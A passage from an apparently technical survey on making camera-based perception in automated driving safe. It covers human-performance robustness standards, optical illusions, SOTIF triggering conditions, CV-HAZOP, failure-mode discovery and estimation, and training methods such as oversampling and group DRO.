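Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replaced the single threshold with a curve of accuracy over the whole range of Δv. They collected answers from 7,718 people, who sorted pictures into 16 categories under 14 kinds of corruption. Their main index measures how much of the human curve a model reproduces:

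index = 1 − (area where the human curve lies above the model's) / (area under the human curve)

A model that is at least as accurate as the average person at every level scores 1. None of the 21 models matched people's accuracy over the full range, and the gaps were widest for blur. Under Gaussian noise, the best three were more accurate than people once Δv passed 0.85, where human accuracy was already falling fast.

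Four types of noise affected people in much the same way, so one human experiment could set the standard for all four. But the models reacted differently to them, so a developer who tests with only one type could miss a failure under another that affects people similarly.

Classifying a photograph is simpler than detecting objects in it, which also requires finding where they are. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, split detection into these two steps:

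precision of detection = precision of locating × precision of classifying the located objects

A detector that meets the requirement for each step also meets the combined one, because an image change that lowers neither factor cannot lower their product. Separating the steps also helps show which one is at fault. Two person detectors had the same average precision, 0.39, but one satisfied the locating requirement to a degree of 0.77 and the classifying requirement to 0.84, while the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. Because misses and false alarms both matter, the project's supplement, *Reliability Requirements*, estimates the range that people tolerate for precision and the range they tolerate for recall, and uses the smaller.

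The group has since worked on using such results in safety cases. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues, 2025) extends AMLAS, an existing process for building safety arguments about machine learning, to cover changes such as frost or dimmer light.

### How good a standard people are

The human standard is practical because a program can check it. Once the human data exist, software can alter the images, calculate Δv, discard any image whose Δv exceeds the threshold and count the errors, without knowing how the component works. The standard is also easy to justify to people outside the field, because the component takes over a task from a human driver. A carmaker would struggle to defend a car that failed to detect a pedestrian whom every passenger could see.

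People and models fail on different images. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) scaled 65 distortion conditions by how much each reduced human accuracy, and compared which images people and models got wrong. People's mistakes matched one another's far more closely than any model's mistakes matched theirs. The point at which people begin to struggle is therefore a poor guide to where a model will, so engineers still have to look for the model's own failure modes.

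Models sometimes recognize distorted images better than people do. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six distortions that models were unlikely to have met in training, such as covering a photograph with patches of other pictures. The study also tested 19 people in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds per image and bonuses for good scores. The best models performed about as well as the best people on three of the distortions and far better on the other three. Models compared less well with people in Shen and colleagues' study, perhaps because it used ordinary blur and noise. The models in *LAION-C* still often erred on different images from people. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same images, their agreement with people ranged from 0 to 0.4. Requiring a model only to match people is too lenient where it can do better.

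Recognising a photograph is also very different from driving. Hu and colleagues' participants saw a still picture for a fifth of a second and answered one question about it, whereas a driver watches a moving scene and must also judge distance and speed. With more time, people would probably recognise objects through heavier frost or blur, so the measured thresholds may be too low for a car.

The standard also permits failures in conditions where people see badly. If drivers fail to notice pedestrians in dark clothes at night, a detector could miss them too and still meet the standard, although the limit derived from accident risk would still apply. Shen and colleagues restrict Δv to changes in pixel values, which leaves out geometric changes, and the 2020 paper left open how to treat a shadow that covers part of an object.

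### Where illusions break the standard

Both requirements concern what happens as an original image deteriorates. An optical illusion usually has no such original, since the picture can be perfectly sharp while the scene itself is misleading. People may also give the wrong answer. In the checker-shadow illusion, two squares have the same brightness, but one looks lighter because it appears to lie in a shadow. A program that compares pixel values gets this right, yet its correct answer would count as an error under a requirement to agree with people.

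The suitable requirement therefore depends on whom the image fools.

| | Does not fool the model | Fools the model |
|---|---|---|
| Does not fool people | Example: a photograph rebuilt from small tiles of other pictures, at mild strength. Requirement: keep recognising the object for as long as people do. | Example: two arcs of different lengths, drawn to resemble an illusion in which they are equal. Requirement: give the answer that people correctly give, within the error limit. |
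| Fools people | Example: a photograph covered with many patches of other pictures, which the best model recognises far more often than the best person. Requirement: match the true scene and ignore what people report. | Example: a brightness or size illusion that also biases an image classifier. Requirement: match the true scene, with another sensor or a narrower operational design domain if the camera cannot. |

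The human standard works best in the top right cell, where people prove that the picture contains enough information. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews several errors of this kind. Changes to a few pixels, invisible to people, led one model to describe two bears as two sheep. The arcs in the table fooled GPT-4o, a vision-language model (one that answers written questions about pictures). Newer models in the same comparison still mistook about half of such fake illusions for real ones, and they did worse when the question began by calling the picture an illusion.

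A more recent test, *GestaltBench* (2026), uses pictures whose subject emerges only when the viewer combines local cues. On the same 60 pictures, two people recognised 67 percent of the subjects, and three current vision-language models recognised between 18 and 30 percent. A standard based on what people can see also needs to define how many people must see it. At least one participant recognised the subject in 107 of 120 pictures, but a majority did so in only 80. A requirement based on the majority would therefore leave out 40 pictures, while one that counted recognition by any participant would leave out 13.

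The bottom right cell, where people and the model make the same error, is the most dangerous. Yang and colleagues report that some classifiers trained only on ordinary photographs respond to brightness and size illusions much as people do, possibly because both rely on similar shortcuts to extract information from limited input. Xu and colleagues found distorted pictures that people and models mislabeled in the same way. The human standard does not require the component to avoid these shared errors, and a supervising driver is a weak safeguard because the same scene fools the driver. Xu and colleagues value human-like errors because they are easier to predict, but a human supervisor can more easily catch errors that people do not share.

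Benchmarks of road and depth illusions need to score models against measurements of the scene. Yang and colleagues suggest that AI should keep some human illusions because they are useful. Their example is road markings that make drivers feel they are going faster, so that they slow down. A car might use this illusion to predict what other drivers will do, but its estimate of its own speed should stay correct.

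### Pictures with two right answers

Some pictures have no single true answer, such as the well-known drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. In *Do you see what I see?*, Newen, Hinkamp and colleagues (2025) built Ambivision, a dataset of more than 200 such pictures. Each shows one animal hidden in the body of another, such as a penguin inside a horse. They made the pictures with ChatGPT, which took around 150 prompts for each successful picture. They then labelled both animals, the position of each animal's eye and which way it looks.

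The researchers then trained standard image classifiers on the pictures and counted either animal as correct. Drawing an arrow to show the gaze, or marking the eye, raised accuracy by more than 20 percent, with marks in random places as a control. A person has to draw these marks, so the gain does not carry over directly to a camera on the road. The scoring rule, which counts an answer as an error only if it names neither animal, is more useful for an error limit.

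This rule is fair for a drawing that contains two animals, but a road scene usually has one true answer, even when the image is too unclear to show it. Suppose a camera records 200 murky shapes that could each be a person or a post, and 60 are people. If the test accepts either label, a component that always answers "post" gets a perfect score and misses all 60 people. If the component has to report both possibilities, the planner can slow down for every shape, although 140 of those slowdowns are unnecessary.

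A fair limit for such scenes would cap how often the component omits a plausible and dangerous reading. It would also cap how many readings the component may report, because a component that listed every class would never omit one. Requiring the component's scores to match the share of people who see each reading would be a mistake, because even if nine in ten people take a shape for a post, the probability that it is one may not be 90%.

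Prediction preservation also needs adjusting. Switching from "duck" to "rabbit" isn't an error in a single picture, but in a moving car, repeated switches between two defensible labels can cause harm if each one erases the object's tracking history, as the changing labels did in Tempe.

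## Finding and listing the failure modes

An error limit has to hold in every condition where the component tends to fail, so a team needs a list of what ISO 21448 calls triggering conditions. In an example from ISO (2022), an automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is whatever in the scene led to the mistake. The standard calls the system's own weakness, such as inaccurate classification, a "performance insufficiency". Retraining may fix that weakness, but such signs will remain on the road. The standard calls a condition a "potential" triggering condition until a team has shown that it can cause the reaction.

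The standard also sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1. Example: overcast daylight, where tests show few errors | Area 2. Example: low sun on a wet road, where the detector misses people |
| Unknown | Area 4. Example: an odd paint scheme that nobody has tested and the detector handles well | Area 3. Example: a shadow that the detector would take for a person, and that nobody has recorded |

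Finding a failure mode moves scenarios from area 3 to area 2, and fixing it moves them to area 1. The aim is to make area 3 as small as possible. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) points out that the standard gives no way to measure the size of the hazardous areas. Size is also a poor guide to danger. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that it refers to the number of scenarios, not their risk. A team that finds fifty very rare failure modes may therefore reduce risk less than a team that finds and fixes one common one.

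### Working through the guide words

A team can start listing failure modes before it has trained anything. In a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which safety engineers have long used on technical systems, experts list the properties of each part of a system and apply guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each property. They then work out what each combination could mean and what harm it could do.

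In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this to computer vision. They traced information from the scene to the algorithm and treated anything that loses information as a hazard. The path runs through light sources, the medium (air, fog or water), objects, the observer (the camera) and the algorithm. They added interactions between objects as a separate location and split the camera into optics and electronics, making seven locations. The locations have 52 parameters in total, which give 884 combinations with 17 guide words. At least three of the authors worked on each location, and after a year they had 947 meaningful entries. The published checklist spreads many entries over several numbered rows, which is probably why Hu and colleagues counted 1,470.

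Row 481 of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* covers part of what happens when low sun shines on a wet road:

| Column | Content | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Object | The road surface |
| Parameter | Reflectance | How the asphalt returns light |
| Guide word | As well as | Two kinds of surface at once |
| Meaning | The object is both shiny and dull | Wet patches lie between dry ones |
| Consequence | Diffuse reflection with glare | The patches throw sunlight into the lens |
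| Hazard | Glare distorts object recognition | The detector misses a pedestrian in front of a bright patch |

The right-hand column is the team's own work, because the checklist is generic and Zendel and colleagues advise rewording its entries for the task. Nearby rows cover other errors. With "more" reflectance, the road acts as a mirror, and the detector may mistake reflected objects for real ones. With the light source "in front of" the camera, the sun overexposes part of the image and causes reflections inside the lens. Each of these effects needs its own test images, even though a driver would call them all glare.

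Some rows of the checklist also apply to optical illusions. One describes a texture that resembles the silhouette of another object and causes a false positive. Another describes a shadow that the algorithm mistakes for an object because the light source is out of view. A third describes an object whose texture is completely different from the expected one, so the algorithm may fail to recognise it. A wall painted to look like open road would fit this third row.

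Zendel and colleagues applied the list to stereo vision, which calculates distance from a pair of cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant, ruled out 552, and could not decide on 106 from the images alone. They then looked for the 289 hazards in three public datasets. KITTI, the most varied, contained 76 of them, or about a quarter. All three datasets mostly lacked the effects of fog and other media, of several light sources together, and of the sensor itself.

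The experts also outlined the affected parts of the images, and Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo algorithms on the full images. The share of wrong pixels inside the outlines was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the share in the whole image. Boxes of the same size in random places gave about the same error as the whole image, so the difference came from the hazards. The results on KITTI were erratic, partly because the laser scanner that supplied the true distances had trouble with the same reflections and dark surfaces. It covered 46 percent of pixels overall but only 37 percent of those inside the outlines. A team that relies on lidar to label its test data may therefore lack labels in the hazardous areas it needs to test. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel et al., 2023) extended the method to lidar and linked many camera hazards, including transparency and reflections, to poorer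 lidar data. This is more evidence against assuming that cameras and lidar fail independently.

The main gap in the checklist is combinations, such as low sun on a wet road, because the analysis examines one parameter at a time and this case involves both a light source and a surface. The 289 entries for stereo vision would form 41,616 pairs, too many for experts to discuss. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses a coverage measure that checks which combinations of scene labels the test data contain. Ten labels with three values each have 59,049 full combinations but only 405 pairs of values, which a moderately sized test set can include. The missing combinations may include absurd scenes (the paper's example is sunshine with snow and a rainbow), so someone has to remove the unlikely ones.

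Guide words also help little in finding faults specific to what a particular network has learned. For example, an expert would not guess from the physics of light that a classifier had learned to recognise bears by the snow behind them.

### Accident records and field logs

Records of real driving add failures that nobody imagined. The bibliography of ISO 21448 lists accident databases, including Britain's STATS19 and the German In-Depth Accident Study. These show where people get hurt and how badly. But they mostly describe human drivers, who don't mistake a hard-edged shadow for a lorry, so they are a weak source of failure modes for a camera.

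A company's own logs and complaints are a more direct source of failure modes. The phantom-braking complaints mention sunshine and shadows, which engineers can reproduce, and NHTSA likewise began its inquiry into glare after crashes. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on the period after release, so engineers should keep adding to the list once customers are driving the car.

Logs don't record what a component failed to detect. If a detector misses a pedestrian and nothing happens, the log looks the same as it would for an empty road. Engineers can find some of these misses by searching for objects that only one sensor detected, objects that were first detected at short range, and moments when the driver braked for no recorded reason. This search can't find objects that every sensor missed and the driver didn't react to.

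With enough logged failures, statistics can suggest conditions that no one has named. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) looks for patterns that turn up in scenes more often than its statistical model allows. It treats such a pattern as a sign of an unlisted triggering condition and adds that condition to the model. An engineer still has to work out what the condition is. For example, a cluster of misses on Monday mornings may be due to low sun on the commuting route.

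### Searching in simulation

Simulation can produce conditions that a test fleet would take years to encounter. The team describes a scenario using ranges of values. For example, a car travels at 20 to 60 km/h, a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h, and the sun is 0 to 20 degrees above the horizon. A program then picks a value from each range and runs the scene.

Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 papers on ways of choosing test conditions. Some methods take values from recorded traffic, some rely on experts, some combine building blocks systematically, and a few choose at random. Optimisation methods score each test and change the values to make the score worse. For a detector, the score could be the largest number of consecutive misses, because consecutive misses made the tracker lose the stopped car in the case Salay and colleagues studied. Such a search might find that the detector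 fails only when the sun is between 6 and 9 degrees high and the pedestrian wears grey, which a checklist would be unlikely to include.

The methods in the review focused on moving road users, especially those methods based on recorded traffic or optimisation. Expert-based and combinational methods also covered roads, signs and weather. Much of the published work is therefore about finding dangerous manoeuvres, while a perception team mainly needs to vary light, surfaces and textures. Birkemeyer and colleagues concluded that none of the existing techniques produced scenarios that met the requirements of ISO 21448.

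A search in simulation can only vary what the simulator models, and a failure it finds may come from how the simulator renders glare rather than from glare itself. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a standard on scenario-based testing, has one annex on constrained random testing to find unknown critical scenarios and another on qualifying the virtual test platform. The team should reproduce a simulated failure with a real camera before listing it as established.

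### Letting software group the errors

Once the component has run on labelled data, the team will have thousands of misses and false alarms. Slice discovery is the automatic search for groups of these errors with something visible in common. *HiBug2* (2025), by Chen, Zhao and Xu, distinguishes two approaches. Older methods cluster the errors by numerical features that a network extracts, and then a person or a captioning program describes each cluster. Newer methods label every image with attributes, such as "night" or "partly hidden", and look for combinations with a high error rate.

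*VISLIX* (2025), by Yan, Xuan and colleagues, clusters a detector's false alarms and misses together with some of the surrounding image. The surroundings can explain an error. In one case, they showed that some barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar. The method treats isolated failures as noise, which is sensible for finding patterns but discards errors that may be the first sign of a new failure mode.

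Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, a study from Apple, start with written guesses. A language model lists conditions that could make the task hard, and adds others based on descriptions of the actual images. One of the guesses is "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model then scores each object between 0 and 1 for how well it fits:

score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

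Here "yes" and "no" are the raw values that the model assigns to each answer. The program keeps a guess only if errors become more frequent as the score rises. It dropped "very distant cars" because the trend was inconsistent. There were too few examples of cars largely hidden by trees to decide.

To test the method, three researchers defined 21 failure patterns in the errors of four detectors. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these patterns and to 21 more for image segmentation. The errors came from about 12,000 images.

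| | Zhang and colleagues | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the ten best matches that belong to the pattern | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Same, misses only | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Same, false alarms only | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Groups proposed | 102 | 3,666 |
| Share of proposed groups related to a real pattern | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Share of real patterns found | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The number of groups matters most in practice, because an engineer would have to reject about 27 false leads from the newer method and more than 2,300 from HiBug2. The groups also helped repair the model. Fine-tuning with extra weight on the hidden bicycles raised average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 for ordinary fine-tuning on bicycle images.

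The method would probably find fewer than 90 percent of the patterns in real use. Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' output with the correct answer wherever an error fit none of the defined patterns, so the test included no unexplained errors. A language model also judged whether each group matched. Most of the success came from general knowledge, which the language model applied much as experts do with guide words, only faster. Guesses made from the task description alone scored 0.62 on the first measure in the table, and guesses from the images alone scored 0.21.

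Slice discovery can't find a failure that the test data don't contain, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if the test data include no footage of wet roads at sunset, grouping the model's errors won't reveal that it fails in those conditions.

### Estimating what is still missing

All four methods leave failure modes undiscovered, but the record of failures itself holds a clue to how many. If almost every new failure is of a familiar type, the list is nearly complete for the driving that produced it. If many types have turned up only once, there are probably others that have not turned up yet. The Good-Turing rule, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, makes this precise:

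P(next failure is of a new type) ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (failures recorded)

Suppose a team has recorded 200 failures, and 14 of them are each the only one of their type. The chance that the next failure is of a new type is then about 14/200, or 7 percent, because 14 of the 200 would have been new to a team that had seen only the other 199.

The estimate is rough because it rests on so few failures. If nine other types had occurred exactly twice, the standard error would be √(14 + 2 × 9 − 14²/200) / 200, or 2.8 percentage points, and the true figure could easily lie between 2 and 12 percent.

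To use the 7 percent in a safety case, a team has to convert it from a share of failures to a rate. If the 200 failures came from 10,000 hours of driving, the component fails about once every 50 hours, and in an unlisted way about once every 700 hours. If one in 1,000 of these unlisted failures causes a severe injury, they would cause about 1.4 severe injuries per million hours, roughly nine times the human rate in the BMW example. A team can use this calculation to check the part of the risk budget that Salay and colleagues set aside for crashes that fit no known pattern.

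The rule assumes that the recorded failures are independent draws from the same mix of conditions that the car will meet in future. That is easy to violate:

- Thirty missed frames of one pedestrian are one failure, not thirty. Counting them separately makes the list look more complete than it is.
- Failures recorded in a Californian summer support an estimate for Californian summers only.
- Failures from a simulation search, or from drives aimed at known problems, do not occur in their natural proportions, so the team has to leave them out.
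- A retrained detector fails differently, and the count has to start again.

The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides the types. Splitting "glare" into glare on wet roads, at tunnel exits and from shop windows creates more types seen once, which raises the estimate. The team should set the level of detail before counting. The estimate doesn't include misses that were never logged.

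More driving may not bring the figure down quickly. If the missing 7 percent consists of types that each account for one failure in 100,000, recording another 2,000 failures would uncover only about 2 percent of those types. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough triggering events may cost more than any developer can afford if the events have a heavy tail, meaning that a great many rare kinds together make up a large share. Developers would then have to reduce the remaining risk with safeguards that work whatever the cause of the error, such as a second sensor or a lower speed.

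### What each entry needs

Each entry in the list of failure modes needs a condition, the expected error, its severity, its frequency and the test data. The word "glare" alone is too vague to be a usable entry, because two engineers would sort the same images differently and nobody could tell when the problem was solved.

| Field | Low sun on a wet road |
|---|---|
| Condition | Sun less than 15 degrees above the horizon and within 30 degrees of the direction of travel; asphalt wet or partly wet |
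| Expected error | The detector misses pedestrians in front of bright patches for half a second or longer |
| Severity | Life-threatening injury; no driver supervising |
| Frequency | 5 in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians |
| Test data | 120 encounters from separate drives, labelled by hand |

To rate how serious a failure is, teams can use the scales in ISO 26262, which Abbaspour and colleagues set out. The scales run from S0 (none) to S3 (life-threatening, survival uncertain) for injuries, and from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) for controllability. Simulation can help show which errors matter. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues fed false perceptions directly to the driving software of a simulated car crossing a junction without traffic lights. They ran 18,356 simulations, about half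 of them with errors. Missed vehicles, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and angle errors all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Gradual position errors along a straight line brought vehicles closer together but did not significantly raise the odds. These results are for one junction and might differ on a motorway.

Frequency is often the hardest field to fill. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists crash data, recorded driving, weather records and road-maintenance reports as possible sources, but finds that none comes in a suitable form. Multiplying the frequencies of separate conditions can mislead when the conditions are related. If the sun is low and ahead for 2 percent of driving time and the road is wet for 10 percent, multiplying gives 0.2 percent for both together, but the true share may be much smaller because rain usually comes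 with cloud. ISO 21448 requires developers to account for such links between scenarios and triggering conditions, and the safest way is to count how often the combination occurs in fleet data.

The test data have to reproduce the problem. To check this, Sahu and Carlan propose adding the new images to the test set and seeing whether measured performance falls. A drop means the images contain something the component handles badly. If there is no drop, the component may handle the condition well or the images may be too mild, and the entry stays a potential triggering condition until the team knows which. Because the team picked these images for their difficulty, the error rate on them applies only to the condition in the entry, and leaving them in the general test set would distort the overall error rate.

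## Training against listed failure modes

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it can fail to make a large improvement in a rare condition. Suppose that 0.5 percent of the training images have glare, and that the detector errs on 40 percent of them and on 2.0 percent of the others. Some adjustment to the network would cut the error rate on the glare images to 10 percent but would slightly raise it on the others.

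| | Error with glare | Error without glare | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 2.0% | 2.19% |
| After | 10% | 2.2% | 2.24% |

The adjustment removes three quarters of the glare errors but raises the average error, so training to minimise average error will not produce it. If the error limits were 12 percent with glare and 2.5 percent without, the adjusted detector would pass and the original would fail. Gauerhof likewise argues, in the doctoral thesis *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, that a function with a worse average score can be the safe choice if it meets its requirements.

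The adjustment lowers the average once glare images make up more than about 0.66 percent of the training set, so doubling their number would be enough.

Memorisation can also reduce accuracy most in rare conditions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues demonstrated this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), using photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. An ordinarily trained network correctly classified every training image and 97.3 percent of the test images, but only 60.0 percent of the test images in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It had in effect memorised the rare training images, and giving them more weight does not prevent that.

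Most experiments on these methods report average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that summarises a detector's precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that this score does not directly give the miss rate at the threshold in use. A higher average precision is therefore a reason to try a method, but the team still has to measure the miss rate and check that it is within the limit.

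### Collecting and oversampling images

The most direct remedy is to record and label more images in the condition. A team that cannot get enough of them can oversample, which means showing the network the existing ones more often. If oversampling raises the share of glare images from 0.5 to 10 percent, each one appears 20 times as often in training.

The team also has to decide which conditions to collect data for. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, a Bosch study, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) fine-tuned a detector on real images from clear weather and one other condition. The table shows its average precision in each condition.

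| Images added | Tested in fog | In rain | At night | In snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 44.6 | 31.9 | 21.8 | 39.8 |
| Rain | 51.1 | 35.9 | 21.5 | 41.0 |
| Night | 46.2 | 32.4 | 24.5 | 37.4 |
| Snow | 51.4 | 34.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 |
| All four | 53.0 | 36.1 | 25.6 | 47.0 |

For rain, night and snow, training on images of the same condition improved detection most. Detection in fog improved more with rain or snow images than with fog images, possibly because the fog images contained fewer difficult objects for the detector to learn from. Differences in difficulty also distort comparisons between conditions. The detector trained on all the images scored 53.0 in fog and 32.3 in clear weather because the clear images had more small and difficult objects.

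When oversampling fails, it is usually because the network memorises the repeated images. If the four bird groups each supplied a quarter of the training images, the network would see each of the 56 rare pictures about 21 times in each pass through the data. More frames from the same drive add little, so the budget is better spent on separate drives and places. Stopping training early also helps by giving the network less time to memorise.

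### Altering and generating images

A team can also turn clear-weather images into bad-weather ones and keep the labels. Simple filters are the cheapest way. Shapiro and colleagues made night images by darkening the picture, weakening its colours and shifting them away from blue. Fog has a physical formula, which Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, applied to 270,000 images:

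foggy pixel = clear pixel × t + fog brightness × (1 − t), where t = e^(−β × distance)

The factor t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and β sets the density of the fog. Distant objects fade first, so the program needs the distance of every pixel, which Mohamed and Huang estimated with a second network.

Nothing in the scene moves, so the boxes stay in the right place, but a label can still become false. Mohamed and Huang kept all the original boxes, even in fog with 50-metre visibility. If visibility means the distance at which 5 percent of an object's contrast remains, a car 150 metres away keeps 0.05³ of its contrast, or one part in 8,000. An ordinary image with 256 brightness levels cannot record a difference that small. The label then trains the detector to report a car that the image does not show, which may lead to false alarms. Removing the labels of objects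 that people can no longer see, using a threshold like the one Hu and colleagues measured, would avoid this.

Image generators can falsify labels by redrawing the objects. Shapiro and colleagues used a diffusion model, a network that builds an image out of random noise, to make simulated scenes look more realistic, and found that it drew cyclists badly. They therefore blended each generated image with the simulated one it came from:

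blended pixel = w × generated pixel + (1 − w) × simulated pixel

The weight w was 0.9 for sky and buildings, 0.3 for pedestrians and 0.1 for cars, so the generator mostly changed the background. Without blending, adding the generator's images to the simulated ones lowered a detector's average precision from 29.9 to 20.6, while the simple filters alone gave 32.5.

Their final training set combined filtered and generated images. They tested it on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The scores measure how much the predicted regions overlap the true ones, where 100 is a perfect match.

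| Added to clear images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 75.1 |
| Filtered images | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 75.9 |
| Filtered and generated images | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| Real bad-weather images | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

The generated images raised the overall score, but the gain came from better results in clear weather. In the four bad conditions they gave no meaningful improvement over the filters, and real images did better in all four. A team whose model performs poorly at night should probably try darkening its training images before it builds a generator.

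Altered images also help diagnose errors, because the scene stays the same while the weather changes. In *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of drone detection, synthetic snow raised the miss rate by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while the share of false detections hardly changed. A team with these results would look for training images with faint objects and give less priority to reducing false detections.

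### Reusing hard examples

In hard-example mining, engineers run the current detector on labelled images, pick out those on which it does worst and train it on them again. According to *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026), carmakers describe a larger version, in which they search their fleet's recordings for scenes similar to a reported failure, label them and add them to the training set.

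A widely used formula, the focal loss, has a similar effect throughout training. A loss is the numerical penalty for a wrong or hesitant answer, and the focal loss shrinks it for easy objects:

focal loss = −α × (1 − p)^γ × log(p)

Here p is the score the network gives to the correct class, α is a constant and γ is usually 2. The factor (1 − p)² is 0.81 for an object with a score of 0.1 and 0.01 for one with a score of 0.9, so objects the network already recognises add little to the loss.

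The main choice is which examples to count as hard. Ranking errors by the braking they would cause, as Kaul and colleagues do, keeps harmless misses from filling the training set. Another option is to collect unusual objects whether or not the detector fails on them. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) builds a training set around construction vehicles, bicycles and other rare objects.

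Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, chose by condition. Their models turn camera images directly into a driving path, but the method would suit a detector as well. In their main task, a pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle. They sorted the scenes into four groups by how soon the car would reach the pedestrian, from 1.1 to 2.0 seconds, and measured the failure rate in each. The next batch of training scenes followed those rates:

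share of new scenes for group b = max(failure rate in b, ε) / Σ max(failure rate in each group, ε)

The small number ε keeps every group in the training batches. With failure rates of 60, 30, 10 and 0 percent and an ε of 5 percent, a batch of 400 scenes would contain 229, 114, 38 and 19 scenes from the four groups. After five rounds, one model avoided a collision in 76.5 percent of test scenes, up from 39.0 percent. Its advantage over the strongest alternative with the same training budget was much smaller, with a collision rate 10.1 percent lower.

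A model trained only on failures can learn a crude response. Luo and colleagues paired each scene with an otherwise identical scene without the pedestrian. Training without these pairs raised the share of scenes without a collision to 94.4 percent, because the model braked indiscriminately. Models trained with the pairs braked unnecessarily in at most 1.3 percent of the empty scenes. For the same reason, a detector trained on pedestrians it missed in glare also needs examples of glare without pedestrians. Even the models trained with the pairs mostly learned to slow down before they reached the parked vehicle, and their braking after the pedestrian appeared improved little. This caution is useful, but it is weak evidence that the models became better at seeing pedestrians.

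Wrong labels are another common cause of failure. If an annotator overlooked a pedestrian, a correct detection counts as a false alarm, and the image may rank among the hardest in the set. Training on it again teaches the detector to repeat the annotator's mistake, so someone has to inspect the hardest images before retraining.

### Changing what training minimises

A team can also leave the images as they are and change the quantity that training minimises. For N training images, of which n_g belong to condition g, the ordinary average loss is

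average loss = (1 / N) × Σ (loss on each image) = Σ (n_g / N) × L_g

L_g is the average loss within condition g, and the last sum runs over the conditions. Glare has a weight of 0.005 in the example at the start. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss in the worst condition instead:

worst-group loss = max(L_1, L_2, …, L_m)

Each listed failure mode can serve as one of the m groups. The algorithm by Sagawa and colleagues multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, then rescales the weights to sum to one and uses them in the next update of the network. As the network improves on glare, for example, the weight for glare falls and another condition gets the largest weight. This adds less than 5 percent to the computing time.

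Sagawa and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training and with oversampling, which drew equally from every group. They tested on the bird pictures, on identifying hair colour in celebrity portraits, and on judging whether two sentences agree. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary | Oversampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Average | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
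| | Worst group | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Hair colour | Average | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| | Worst group | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Sentences | Average | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| | Worst group | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy in all three tasks but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Oversampling came close on the images but backfired on the sentences, where the network fitted the rare group extremely well in training and did worse on the others as a result.

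These results depend on preventing memorisation. With standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1 percent accuracy in the worst group on hair colour. The network had fitted every training image, so the loss was close to zero in all groups and weighting the groups differently made no difference. A strong penalty on large network weights raised worst-group accuracy to 86.7 percent for group DRO but lowered it to 37.8 percent for ordinary training.

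Group DRO also does badly when one group has many wrong labels, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. The loss in that group stays high unless the network memorises the errors. This is a danger when lidar supplies the labels, because lidar has trouble in many of the same conditions as cameras. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao et al., 2026) analyses a version that tolerates arbitrary label noise and can penalise group weights that are far from equal. Its guarantee covers only a single artificial neuron, not a full detector.

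### Weighting errors by their risk

The condition with the highest loss is not always the most dangerous one. A risk-weighted loss adds a term for the harm that an error is likely to cause:

risk-weighted loss = ordinary loss + λ × ρ(true state, error)

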